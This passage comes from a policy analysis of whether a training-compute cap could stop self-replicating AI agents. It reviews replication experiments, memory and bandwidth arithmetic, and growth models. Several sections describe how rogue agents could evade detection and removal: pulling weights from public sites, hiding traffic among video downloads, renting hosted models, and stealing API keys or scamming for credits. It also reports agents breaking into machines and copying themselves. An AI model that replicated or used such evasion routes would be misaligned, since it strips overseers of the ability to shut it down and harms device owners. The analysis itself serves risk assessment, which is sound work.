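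A much larger set of experiments also suggests that the model matters more than the scaffolding. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analysed more than 25,000 runs by agents on scientific tasks. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical analysis could explain, and the choice of scaffolding for only 1.5%. But they compared just two standard designs, both of which gave the model tools and a working loop, and comparing such similar designs could make scaffolding look less important than it is. The result is good evidence that switching between ordinary designs won't help much, but it doesn't rule out large gains from an unusually good one.

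Another part of the study, in which researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, is more informative about replication. One or two steps were enough to improve results on tasks with a well-defined procedure. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents needed almost the entire solution. For an agent, copying itself to a machine it is already allowed to use is mostly a matter of following a procedure. Surviving while people try to remove the copies involves many more unexpected problems, so hints from a person or from scaffolding would probably help less.

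A large relative gain can also leave a model quite weak. *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) used three copies of Qwen3-8B as a team, in which one did the work, one summarised progress and one corrected mistakes. This roughly doubled the model's success rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, but only to 8.9%. An older model with 33 billion parameters completed 7.1% of the tasks.

Extra inference also slows a replicating agent down. The copies in Palisade's four-country chain took about 54 minutes each. If all of that time had gone into reasoning, then with 80 times as much inference on the same chip, each copy would have taken three days, and the machine's owner would have had more time to notice.

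### Limits on post-training

Post-training is the one route that always changes the weights, so a treaty can limit it in FLOP. The MIRI draft sets this limit at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main cap. For a model at the cap, that is far more than most methods in the 2023 survey would need. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would use 10^22 FLOP, and fine-tuning with 0.1% would use 10^21. Reasoning training could use up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate, so the limit might block some of it.

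The same limit is proportionally stricter for a larger model that existed before the treaty. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 10^23 FLOP is 1% of the original training compute. AI Singapore's further training of Llama 3.1 70B on 200 billion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the limit. So the limit would prevent major changes to existing models but allow a good deal of training on agent tasks.

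Lowering the post-training limit would catch more training runs, but it would soon become unenforceable. At half their peak speed, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could complete a 10^21 FLOP run in about a day and a half. A limit at that level would also forbid much harmless fine-tuning by universities and small firms. The limit would also have to apply to the total of all post-training on a model, or developers could split one large run into several small ones.

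A treaty would have to say how to count the compute used in reinforcement learning. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on only the best, generating them takes 20 operations (2 for each attempt) for every 6 spent on training. A rule that counted only the training would miss about 77% of the compute. The European Commission's rule on synthetic data, which counts discarded samples, would be a better basis for a treaty.

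Post-training has also grown since the 2023 survey. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A limit on post-training would restrict that approach much more than it would have restricted the light fine-tuning of 2023, so the limit is more useful now, though it still can't stop the small runs.

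### Why no FLOP limit reaches scaffolding

Someone can write new scaffolding on a laptop years after a model's training ended and send it to anyone who has the weights. Even inspectors who watched every AI chip in the world would see no training run. A replicating agent with good scaffolding can also pass it on to its copies, as Palisade Research's agents did when they copied their scaffolding along with the weights.

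A cap can't make up for this by controlling training more tightly. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports attempts to train models to match the benefits of scaffolding without using it. Models of the same size still performed worse than the original models with scaffolding, while larger models, or ones that reasoned for longer, narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a mathematical reason. If a widely believed but unproven assumption about the difficulty of search problems is true, scaffolding that carries out a search can solve problems that a model can't solve with only a little reasoning. So scaffolding can give a small model abilities that would otherwise require a larger model or more inference.

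*Beyond Compute*, a 2025 conference paper by Watson, proposes replacing the focus on compute with a weighted score. Training compute would count for 7%, scaffolding and tool use for 4%, inference for 9%, and autonomy and agency for 11%, with nine other factors making up the rest. The score covers all four routes, but the paper doesn't derive the weights from evidence. A system with the maximum rating for autonomy and zero for everything else would score only 1.1 out of 10. Regulators would also have to observe a system running to rate its autonomy, so they couldn't use the score to decide in advance which training runs to forbid.

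Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators test models with the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do, and apply safeguards before the model reaches the dangerous level. They add that developers can monitor how customers use a model and block risky enhancements. Developers who keep the weights private can still do this if better scaffolding appears after release, but nobody can do it for an open-weight model, so its safety margin has to be large enough from the start.

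## What hardware would the copies need, and would a cap make them easier to run?

A copy needs one machine, or several linked machines, with enough memory to hold the model's weights: about 14 GB for a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, and about 744 GB for one with 744 billion. A low cap keeps new models weaker, but weaker models are usually smaller, so they run on many more machines. In October 2026 Anthropic showed that 15 cheap TV boxes could together run a 26-billion-parameter model, very slowly. The only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's replication test was far too large for such devices. An agent could also avoid needing this much memory by copying only its instructions and renting a model that a company hosts.

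### How much memory a copy takes

The memory needed for a model's weights is:

M = N × b

Here N is the number of parameters and b the number of bytes used to store each one. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. Anyone can round them to 8 bits (1 byte) or 4 bits (half a byte), at some cost in quality. For 27 billion parameters at 4 bits and 744 billion at 8 bits:

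- (27 × 10^9) × 0.5 = 13.5 × 10^9 bytes, or about 14 GB
- (744 × 10^9) × 1 = 744 × 10^9 bytes, or 744 GB

Actual download sizes are close to what the rule predicts. Tencent's open-weight model Hy4 Preview has 770 billion parameters, so at 16 bits per parameter it should take 1.54 terabytes. Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the total number of parameters, not just the active ones that count towards training compute, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token.

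| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |

These are minimums, since the machine also needs memory for the text the model is working on, which can be a lot in a long task.

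An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough to hold any model in the table except GLM-5.2 if the weights are stored at 4 bits. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. GLM-5.2 would need ten H100s at 8 bits. At the rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour used earlier, a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model would have to earn about €46 a day to pay for its hardware, and a copy of GLM-5.2 about €456.

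Suitable machines used to be rare outside data centres. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) described prototype malware that used a language model on the infected computer. Its creator said it would work only on high-end workstations and a new class of PCs with dedicated AI hardware. A year later, *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026) reported that Meta's 816-billion-parameter open-weight model runs on two Mac Studios, Apple desktop computers. If the model were stored at 4 bits per parameter, each computer would have to hold about 204 GB.

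The chip limits in existing treaty drafts wouldn't prevent the copies from running. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored have 1,280 GB of memory together, so they could run GLM-5.2 at 8 bits immediately, though they would need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

### What size of model a cap allows

A common rule of thumb is that a developer gets the most capability from a fixed amount of training compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula C = 6ND gives:

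C = 120N², so N = √(C / 120)

A cap of 10^24 FLOP then allows a dense model of about 91 billion parameters. Developers often train smaller models for much longer, because a small model costs less to run for millions of customers. Meta used about 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 70B, and Alibaba used up to about 1,200 for Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the largest dense model under each cap at these ratios, and the memory it needs at 4 bits.

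| Cap | 20 tokens per parameter | 214 tokens per parameter | 1,200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion (46 GB) | 28 billion (14 GB) | 12 billion (6 GB) |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion (144 GB) | 88 billion (44 GB) | 37 billion (19 GB) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 910 billion (456 GB) | 280 billion (139 GB) | 120 billion (59 GB) |

If models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, lowering the cap a hundredfold makes the largest model ten times smaller. A model at the 10^26 cap needs six H100s to run, while one at the 10^24 cap needs only one. The smaller model is less capable, which is the purpose of the cap. But its hardware costs less to rent, it is quicker to move, and it can run on many more of the machines an agent might break into.

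This drawback is limited, because developers already release small models even with no cap in place. A cap would make small models more dangerous only if it led developers to improve them faster. That could happen, since laboratories barred from training large models would have more staff and chips for work on small ones.

A cap would also give developers a reason to build larger models. To get the most capable lawful model from limited training compute, a laboratory would train a larger model on fewer tokens, moving back towards 20 tokens per parameter. It could also use a mixture of experts. For example, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train one with 1 trillion parameters, 30 billion of them active, on about 5.6 trillion tokens. That model would need 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the strongest lawful models wouldn't necessarily be easy to copy.

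The bigger problem is that a cap has the least effect on models that fit on the most machines. Qwen3.5-9B would stay below 10^24 FLOP unless Alibaba trained it on more than 18 trillion tokens. Gemma4-26B-A4B, which has about 4 billion active parameters judging by its name, would stay below it up to about 42 trillion tokens. Training it on 18 trillion tokens would take 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so only a cap below that would forbid it. Anthropic included both models in its experiments with cheap hardware.

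### Running a model on TV boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, investigated whether copies could run on household devices. They ran Gemma4-26B-A4B on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each box held two of the model's layers, so every token had to pass through all 15 boxes in turn (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules*, 2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 a day.

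An agent can do very little at that speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic estimates Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a working model on a new host, which implies about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. Each copy in Palisade's four-country chain, which ran on data-centre chips, took less than an hour.

The boxes were also on one local network. If they were in 15 homes and each handover took an extra 50 milliseconds, the speed would fall to about 0.3 tokens per second. Each box also had 4 GB of memory, more than many cheap boxes have.

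In another experiment, the small model Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including Apple computers, a gaming PC, ordinary servers and specialised AI chips from Google and AMD. This is an advantage over a conventional worm, whose author has to prepare it for each kind of machine in advance. But setting up a model is only one step of replication.

For the full sequence, the researchers used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It did not copy itself, because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Instead, it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak agent and never made a copy in the cluster experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so there is little reason to expect the installed models could have continued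 the spread without GLM-5.2.

The devices also accepted commands without a login. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the researchers as warning that this makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 did badly when it had to break in. In an Anthropic test that Willison quotes, it never took full control of a program by exploiting a flaw, while its successor GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of trials.

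Anthropic has therefore shown that cheap devices can run a medium-sized model, that a small model can install a model on many kinds of hardware, and that a very large model can spread a small one through undefended devices. No single model did all of this, because the models that could complete the sequence were too big for the devices.

### Could such a slow replicator grow?

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. Whether the number of copies would grow depends on how quickly people clean the infected devices. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports the researchers' comparison with Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked home devices. When internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

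If devices are cleaned at a steady rate, half the infections disappear every 3.8 days with quarantine and every 7.2 days without notification. A population that would otherwise double every three days would keep growing in both cases. One that would otherwise double every five days would grow without notification but shrink under quarantine.

Splitting a model across many boxes makes survival harder, because if any one box drops out, the model loses two of its layers and stops working. At the Mirai rates, a group of 15 would lose its first box after about 9 hours on average with quarantine, and after about 17 hours without notification. The agent would need spare boxes that already held the same layers, since setting up a replacement from scratch could take days.

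Even a huge network of such devices would have little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked hardware, mostly Android TV boxes, infected more than two million devices at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100s. Anyone could rent that many H100s for about €1,800 a day at the price used above.

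Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years, even at 28 hours per device. The actual spread would be faster because each new copy would share the work. Going from one group of 15 boxes to 133,000 groups takes about 17 doublings. If Gemma had to spend 71 hours on every box, each doubling would take 44 days and all 17 would take about two years. If it could work out the set-up once per group and repeat it automatically on identical boxes, each doubling would take about three days and all 17 would take about 50 days. Both estimates assume that nobody removes copies and that the agent never runs out of targets.

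Anthropic estimates that one H100 has as much computing power as about 50,000 TV boxes. A single server with eight H100s would give an agent as much computing power as 400,000 hijacked boxes, so one break-in at a data centre could matter more than months of spreading through homes. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* points out that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

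### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that small replicators "may be possible soon after". The Straits Times reports their forecast more strongly, as a prediction that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

The forecast has several weak points. Anthropic based it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Benchmark averages predict replication only moderately well, so a small model could match GLM-5.2's score and still fail to replicate. Even with higher scores, small models may still make mistakes when they combine the steps of replication. A 30-billion-parameter model would also be about 1/25 the size of GLM-5.2, so developers would have to halve the size needed for this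 level of capability four to five times.

News from later in the year bears on the forecast only indirectly:

- METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If small open-weight models sped up as well, the historical rate would be too cautious. But METR studied one company with closed models and far more compute than most.
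- In November, Meta released Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive agent tasks, and Thinking Machines Lab and Baidu released lower-cost models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Baidu also published its model's weights. A low price doesn't show that a model is small, let alone that it can replicate.

Models can shrink quickly without losing capability. The newsletter *Newsroom Test* reports that an earlier release, Google's Gemma 4 12B, matches the 26-billion-parameter version with half the memory and runs on a laptop with 16 GB. This is one of the halvings the forecast needs, but it started from a much weaker model than GLM-5.2.

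This evidence neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. A good test would run the best open-weight models with 30 billion parameters or fewer through the same eight-device sequence, with no larger model directing them. Success would still not show whether the model could break into defended devices and do the work at 0.39 tokens per second.

The forecast matters for a treaty even if it is a year or two early. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would probably allow developers to train a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, so it would block a small replicator only if it also slowed the progress that makes small models better. It might do that by keeping developers from training stronger teacher models, but GLM-5.2's weights are already public, and it could still serve as a teacher.

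### Are the weights too large to move?

Sceptics have argued that AI models are too large to move around efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). How much the size matters depends on the model and the connection:

| Weights | Home upload, 20 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
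|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits (14 GB) | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 744 billion parameters at 8 bits (744 GB) | 3.4 days | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |

Transferring a small model would add only a minor delay, since an agent on TV boxes would spend far longer working out how to set up the copy than sending it. Transfer time is a much stronger objection for a model like GLM-5.2 on a home connection, but few homes have hardware that could run it. Between data centres, its weights could arrive within minutes or hours.

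Tom's Hardware argues that sending multi-gigabyte files and running a model across many devices would create so much traffic that it would be very easy to detect. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests monitoring for large transfers of model files as a defence, along with watching for unusual communication and scanning by devices.

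Traffic volume alone may not reveal that a small model is being copied. TV boxes download many gigabytes of video, so a 14 GB download would hardly stand out. An upload of that size from a TV box would be more unusual, but an agent could avoid it by having the new host download an open-weight model from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did. The website's owner could look for these downloads, but they would be mixed in with those of ordinary users.

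The boxes might not need to send each other much data either. Suppose each box passes 5,000 numbers of 2 bytes each to the next box for every token. At 0.39 tokens per second, that is about 4 kilobytes per second, far less than a video stream. Reading long prompts would add to the traffic. An internet provider would be more likely to notice the pattern of the traffic than its volume, since TV boxes in different homes don't normally exchange data all day.

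So model size gives people more protection against the largest models than against small ones. A cap that shifts development towards smaller models would weaken this protection, though mixture-of-experts models with many parameters would preserve some of it.

### Copies without weights

An agent can copy itself without copying a model if the new copy pays a company to run one for it over the internet. The copy can then run on a cheap server with no AI chip. The agent's scaffolding may be public software, and only a few text files, with its instructions and notes from earlier work, may distinguish it from other agents. These files can be as small as 50 kilobytes, about 280,000 times smaller than the 14 GB model.

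Under this arrangement, the company can close the agent's account. But several companies may host the same open-weight model, so an agent that loses one account could open another elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had bought from Anthropic.

Such an agent would also be hard to find by its level of use. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. A thousand agents using 10 million tokens a day each would account for only one in 4,000 of those tokens.

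Hosted models are cheap as well. PYMNTS gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, so reading 10 million tokens costs $1, though output tokens cost extra. An agent might earn that money or steal it. Anthropic's researchers warn that future replicators could steal API keys, the codes that let software use a hosted model at the account holder's expense. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes their suggestion that a model might also scam people for compute credits.

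When an agent rents its model from a company, it copies only text files and ordinary software, so a training cap wouldn't stop the copying. A lower cap wouldn't make the copies easier to run either, because the company supplies the hardware whatever the model's size. A cap could only make the rented model less capable. But companies could keep hosting models trained before the treaty, and an agent would probably rent one of those if the new ones were weaker.

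Copying text files is also much easier than installing a large model, so an agent might manage it even if its underlying model fails the tests in earlier sections. A cap based on the least training compute used for any model that has made a working copy of a model's weights could therefore be too high to block this kind of replication. The harder steps would be opening accounts and paying the bills, and RepliBench results were mixed on both.

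An agent could also combine the two methods by renting a strong model to break into machines and set up copies, and leaving a small model on each machine to keep the copies running if the company closed the account. GLM-5.2 did much the same in Anthropic's test, running on a separate server and installing an 8-billion-parameter model on each device. A training cap alone could prevent this only if it stopped anyone from training the large model in the first place, because closing the account later would leave the small models in place.

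## Would rogue replicating agents be dangerous enough to justify a global cap?

A population of AI agents that nobody could switch off would be a serious new danger, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it would be catastrophic by itself. It would grow only if copies multiplied faster than people removed them, and nobody has measured either rate outside a test. The better-supported worry is that replication would make an agent with other dangerous abilities much harder to stop. This worry could justify a global cap, though probably one higher than a cap meant to block replication itself.

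### The case for treating replication as a global danger

Developers can stop a closed model that misbehaves by shutting down the servers it runs on, but they lose that power if the model gets onto other people's hardware. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Aguirre describes how an agent might escape its developer's control by renting computing power from a cloud company, or using a machine without its owner's knowledge, and then obtain money or more hardware. Air and colleagues point out that people would have to disable every copy, and that there is "no single off switch". The copies could also be in many countries. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, Palisade's agents crossed borders as easily as they moved between machines in one region, which the researchers call a jurisdictional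 nightmare for anyone trying to shut such agents down.

A conventional worm stops spreading when people fix the flaws it relies on, but an AI agent could look for another way in. SC Media's *Anthropic researchers demonstrate autonomous AI replication on IoT devices* contrasts such agents with Mirai and Kimwolf, which depended on particular devices or flaws. Many cheap devices never get fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier explains in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that the owner of a flawed home router often has to throw it away and buy a new one.

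The agents would also benefit from having many copies and more time. If one copy fails, the others can keep trying, and those that succeed can pass on what they have learned. Slow growth might even help them, because defenders could find it harder to detect than a sudden spread.

The most important argument is that a replicating agent could become more dangerous over time. A botnet, or network of hijacked machines under common control, normally has only the abilities its operators give it, but a replicating agent could replace its own model whenever somebody released a better one, while keeping the machines, accounts and money it already had. An agent that was only a nuisance one year could become dangerous the next if people hadn't been able to remove it, so a mistake made with a weak model would still matter when much stronger ones existed.

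Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could hijack the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and keep it as a lasting botnet. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The damage could grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

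Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments worldwide to coordinate. He doesn't conclude that governments should cap training compute, and he writes that pacing does not mean halting model training. His warning is about swarms of frontier models, while Zhou and Freeman, at the same company, are concerned with small models on household devices. A cap of 10^26 FLOP might prevent the swarms but do nothing about the small models.

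### When copies multiply faster than people remove them

A simple growth model helps to separate these arguments. Let b be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day on average, and d the rate at which copies are removed, so that a copy survives for 1/d days on average. If N₀ copies are running at the start, then after t days there are:

N = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

The population grows if b is greater than d and shrinks if it is smaller. Suppose that 100 copies are running, and that each makes a new one every four days (b = 0.25) and survives for ten (d = 0.1). After 30 days:

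100 × e^(0.15 × 30) ≈ 9,000 copies

Now suppose that defenders find copies faster, so that each survives for only two days (d = 0.5):

100 × e^(−0.25 × 30) ≈ 0.06 copies

An expected number this far below one means that the copies have almost certainly died out.

The argument about the missing off switch is therefore weaker than it sounds. Defenders have to remove every copy eventually, but they can do it gradually by keeping d above b for long enough. At the rates in the second case, they would take about five weeks to reduce 9,000 copies to the last one. They would have to keep up the effort throughout, since any surviving copies could multiply again once people stopped looking.

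Chance matters when there are only a few copies. At the rates in the first case, a single copy has a 40% chance (d/b) that it and all its descendants die out, even though the average population grows. With five copies that succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five lines die out is about 1% (0.4^5). An agent that escaped once by accident might die out, but somebody who released it repeatedly would probably establish a lasting population.

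Adaptation can change the rates at which agents copy themselves (b) and are lost (d). If b is 0.2 and d is 0.3, the population shrinks. In Anthropic's tests, inherited notes raised a small model's success rate at one step from 45% to as much as 84%. If that step were the only bottleneck, the notes would nearly double b, to about 0.37, and the population would start to grow. But defenders also learn, and once they recognise the agent's habits, they can raise d for every copy at once.

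### What Palisade's simulator assumes

Using the results for Claude Opus, Palisade's public simulator projected 13,000 copies within twelve hours. According to The Decoder, the simulator chains copies together using the replication times and success rates from the experiments, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The researchers call the figure an upper limit because their targets had weak defences and the agents knew which machines to attack.

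Starting from one copy, 13,000 copies in twelve hours means that the population doubles about every 53 minutes. In the growth model, that is a b of about 0.79 per hour with nobody removing copies. A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. If each copy makes an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, then after 16 rounds there are:

1.81^16 ≈ 13,000 copies

This calculation assumes every copy is as capable as Opus, but the copies that Opus installed were Qwen models. The table shows the same calculation using the open-weight models' success rates, still with unlimited targets and nobody removing copies.

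| Success rate per attempt | Where the rate comes from | Copies after twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6, installing Qwen's weights | About 13,000 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B, first target | About 96 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B, first target | About 16 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B, third stage | Between 2 and 3 |

Success rates have risen quickly, so the top row may become realistic for open-weight models. The assumption about targets is harder to defend. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s in the experiments, so 13,000 copies would occupy 26,000 of these chips, worth about $800 million at the price in the MIRI draft. Another twelve hours at the same rate would produce 169 million copies, which would need 338 million chips, far more than anyone has made.

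The calculation does show that human defenders would be much too slow if suitable targets were plentiful. To stop growth at this rate by removing copies, they would have to find each one within about 76 minutes on average, whereas companies typically take days to notice an intruder. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how many servers have the right chips and are also poorly defended. If there were only a thousand, the agents might take most of them within a day and then have nowhere left to spread while the owners cleaned up. The disruption would be limited to those servers' owners and would not extend across the internet.

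Millions of household devices are poorly defended, but each has so little computing power that copying an AI system takes days, which gives internet providers time to act.

### The damage botnets have done

Botnets have existed since the early days of the internet, as The Korea Times notes, and criminals use them to send spam, spread malware and flood companies with bogus traffic. The Kimwolf botnet spread without help from a language model. In Schneier's view, AI adds speed and scale to the existing risk of hijacked gadgets.

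Measured losses from earlier botnets are far below Amodei's figure. *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Mirai cost Sony about $2.7 million. The low end of what Amodei fears, $100 billion, is about 37,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Sony was only one of Mirai's victims and Mirai was a fairly crude tool. An agent that could break into company networks might do much more damage with the same number of devices.

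A cybersecurity firm's faulty 2024 update is a better guide to how a very large loss could happen. Gulf News recounts that it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks, small businesses and government offices around the world, although nobody intended any harm. So many organisations relied on the same few suppliers that one error reached all of them. To cause damage in the hundreds of billions, agents would probably have to disable shared services like these and keep them disabled, rather than just hijack a large number of TV boxes.

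Containment also costs money, and the people who could pay for it often have little reason to. Bonifacic cites the researcher Michael Bailey on the economics of attackers and defenders. In the growth model, attackers can spend money to raise b, and defenders can spend money to raise d. The owner of an infected TV box may notice nothing wrong with it, so the harm from leaving it infected falls on somebody else. Internet providers removed Mirai faster when they quarantined infected customers, but a quarantine annoys customers and takes staff. If nobody pays for such work, a botnet can survive for years even though stopping it would be technically easy.

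This history partly supports the sceptics, because it suggests that defenders could keep the number of weak agents down at a bearable cost. But operators normally run a botnet for a purpose and may give it up when it stops being profitable or the police arrest them. If an agent had no operator, the police would have nobody to arrest, and the agent might keep running at a loss.

### Could the agents pay their way, and what could they do?

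Another objection is that a rogue agent would struggle to earn enough to pay for its computing. It would be bidding for the same chips as companies and governments. At the cloud prices that Air and colleagues give, the two H100s for Qwen3.5-122B cost $5 to $8 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $120 to $192 a day to keep running, and more to pay for another copy. It would be competing for work with firms that have the same models or better ones, along with staff, customers and bulk discounts. A person with exclusive use of a model years ahead of everyone else's might get rich from it, but a rogue agent would more likely have a model that its competitors already had, or a weaker one.

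One reply to this argument is that models are getting cheaper to run, so an agent's bills should fall. This helps the agent less than one might think, because its competitors' bills will fall too and they can lower their prices. A more convincing reply is that an agent can steal computing power instead of paying for it. It would still face competition from criminals, who already break into machines to mine cryptocurrency and would want the same ones. The argument about hosting costs therefore gives good reason to doubt that agents would spread by honest work, but much less reason to doubt that they would spread by theft.

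Rogue agents that survive might still achieve little. Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, argues in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. If he is right, the first agents to spread would run models much weaker than the most advanced ones. Even two million hijacked TV boxes would have only about the computing power of 40 H100s. That might be enough for large-scale fraud and harassment, but hardly enough to outwit organisations that own thousands of times as many chips.

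Those organisations can also use AI for defence. The Decoder reports that AI agents could help people find and patch flaws, and calls the future balance between attack and defence an open question. Patching won't help with devices that can't be updated, but AI could help internet providers notice unusual traffic. A cap would keep stronger models from both attackers and defenders. Attackers would still have every open-weight model released before the treaty, while defenders would keep any closed models the treaty still allowed, which would probably be better than the open ones for some years.

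None of this protects against agents whose abilities make them dangerous even in small numbers. A single copy that could disable a power grid would be more dangerous than 100,000 copies that could only send spam.

### Where the experts disagree

Experts reacted quite differently to Anthropic's October experiments, Geo News (2026) reports. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He thought running a small model on cheap TV boxes did not amount to a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise, and thought a system that spread without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considered the scenario reasonable to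 think about after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said its likelihood was unknown, neither zero nor guaranteed.

These views conflict less than they seem, because Martin was talking about the present and Li about what would follow if a small model completed the sequence by itself. The experiments support Martin, since no small model did. A treaty could take years to negotiate, so its drafters have to care more about Li's question, but they can't assume the answer.

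Experts disagree more fundamentally about whether AI agents or people are the problem. Watkins expects criminals to use agents to speed up familiar attacks, and for now he ranks self-replication below ransomware and stolen passwords. Gulf News reports that Vishal Misra of Columbia University and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne blame this year's break-ins on poor security at the companies, not on agents with aims of their own. That is a strong argument for better security, but it is less reassuring about replication, because a careless company could release a replicating agent as easily as a malicious one could.

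Air and colleagues expect deliberate release to be the easier route, since a person can start with public weights and doesn't have to steal any. They suggest that criminals and state-backed groups would want such agents for spying, evading sanctions or keeping access to networks that defenders keep cleaning. An agent that replaces its lost copies would be useful to them even if it earned no money.

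Official assessments are cautious. *RepliBench*, a 2025 paper by Black, Stickland and colleagues, calls uncontrollable replication "a critical safety risk" but found that the models tested posed no credible threat of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It added that experts differed widely on how likely a loss of control was. The report does not recommend particular policies, so it neither supports nor opposes a cap. It also came out three months before Palisade's agents broke into other machines and copied themselves there.

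### Three claims about the danger

People who call replication dangerous may mean any of three things, and each has different consequences for a cap.

One argument for a global cap is that replicating agents that spread beyond control would be catastrophic, whatever else they could do. If this were true, it would justify a worldwide ban on training models that can sustain themselves, and the cap would have to be set below the compute at which that ability appears.

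Such a cap would be expensive. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so lowering it by just 0.5% would cost about $550 billion a year. Preventing one botnet that does $300 billion in damage every five years would save $60 billion a year, about a ninth of that cost. A cap could also delay medical progress. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His company sells AI, and his forecast may be far too optimistic, but about 60 million people die each year. If better models could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths.

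The result is very different if the danger is the collapse of civilisation. Suppose a collapse would destroy the equivalent of a century of today's output. A cap costing $550 billion a year would then be worth its economic cost if it lowered the yearly chance of collapse by one in 20,000. Someone who thinks replication alone creates a risk of that size can reasonably support a strict cap. But they also need to explain how the agents would do so much harm once they had spread, and they can't get that explanation from the history of botnets or the replication tests.

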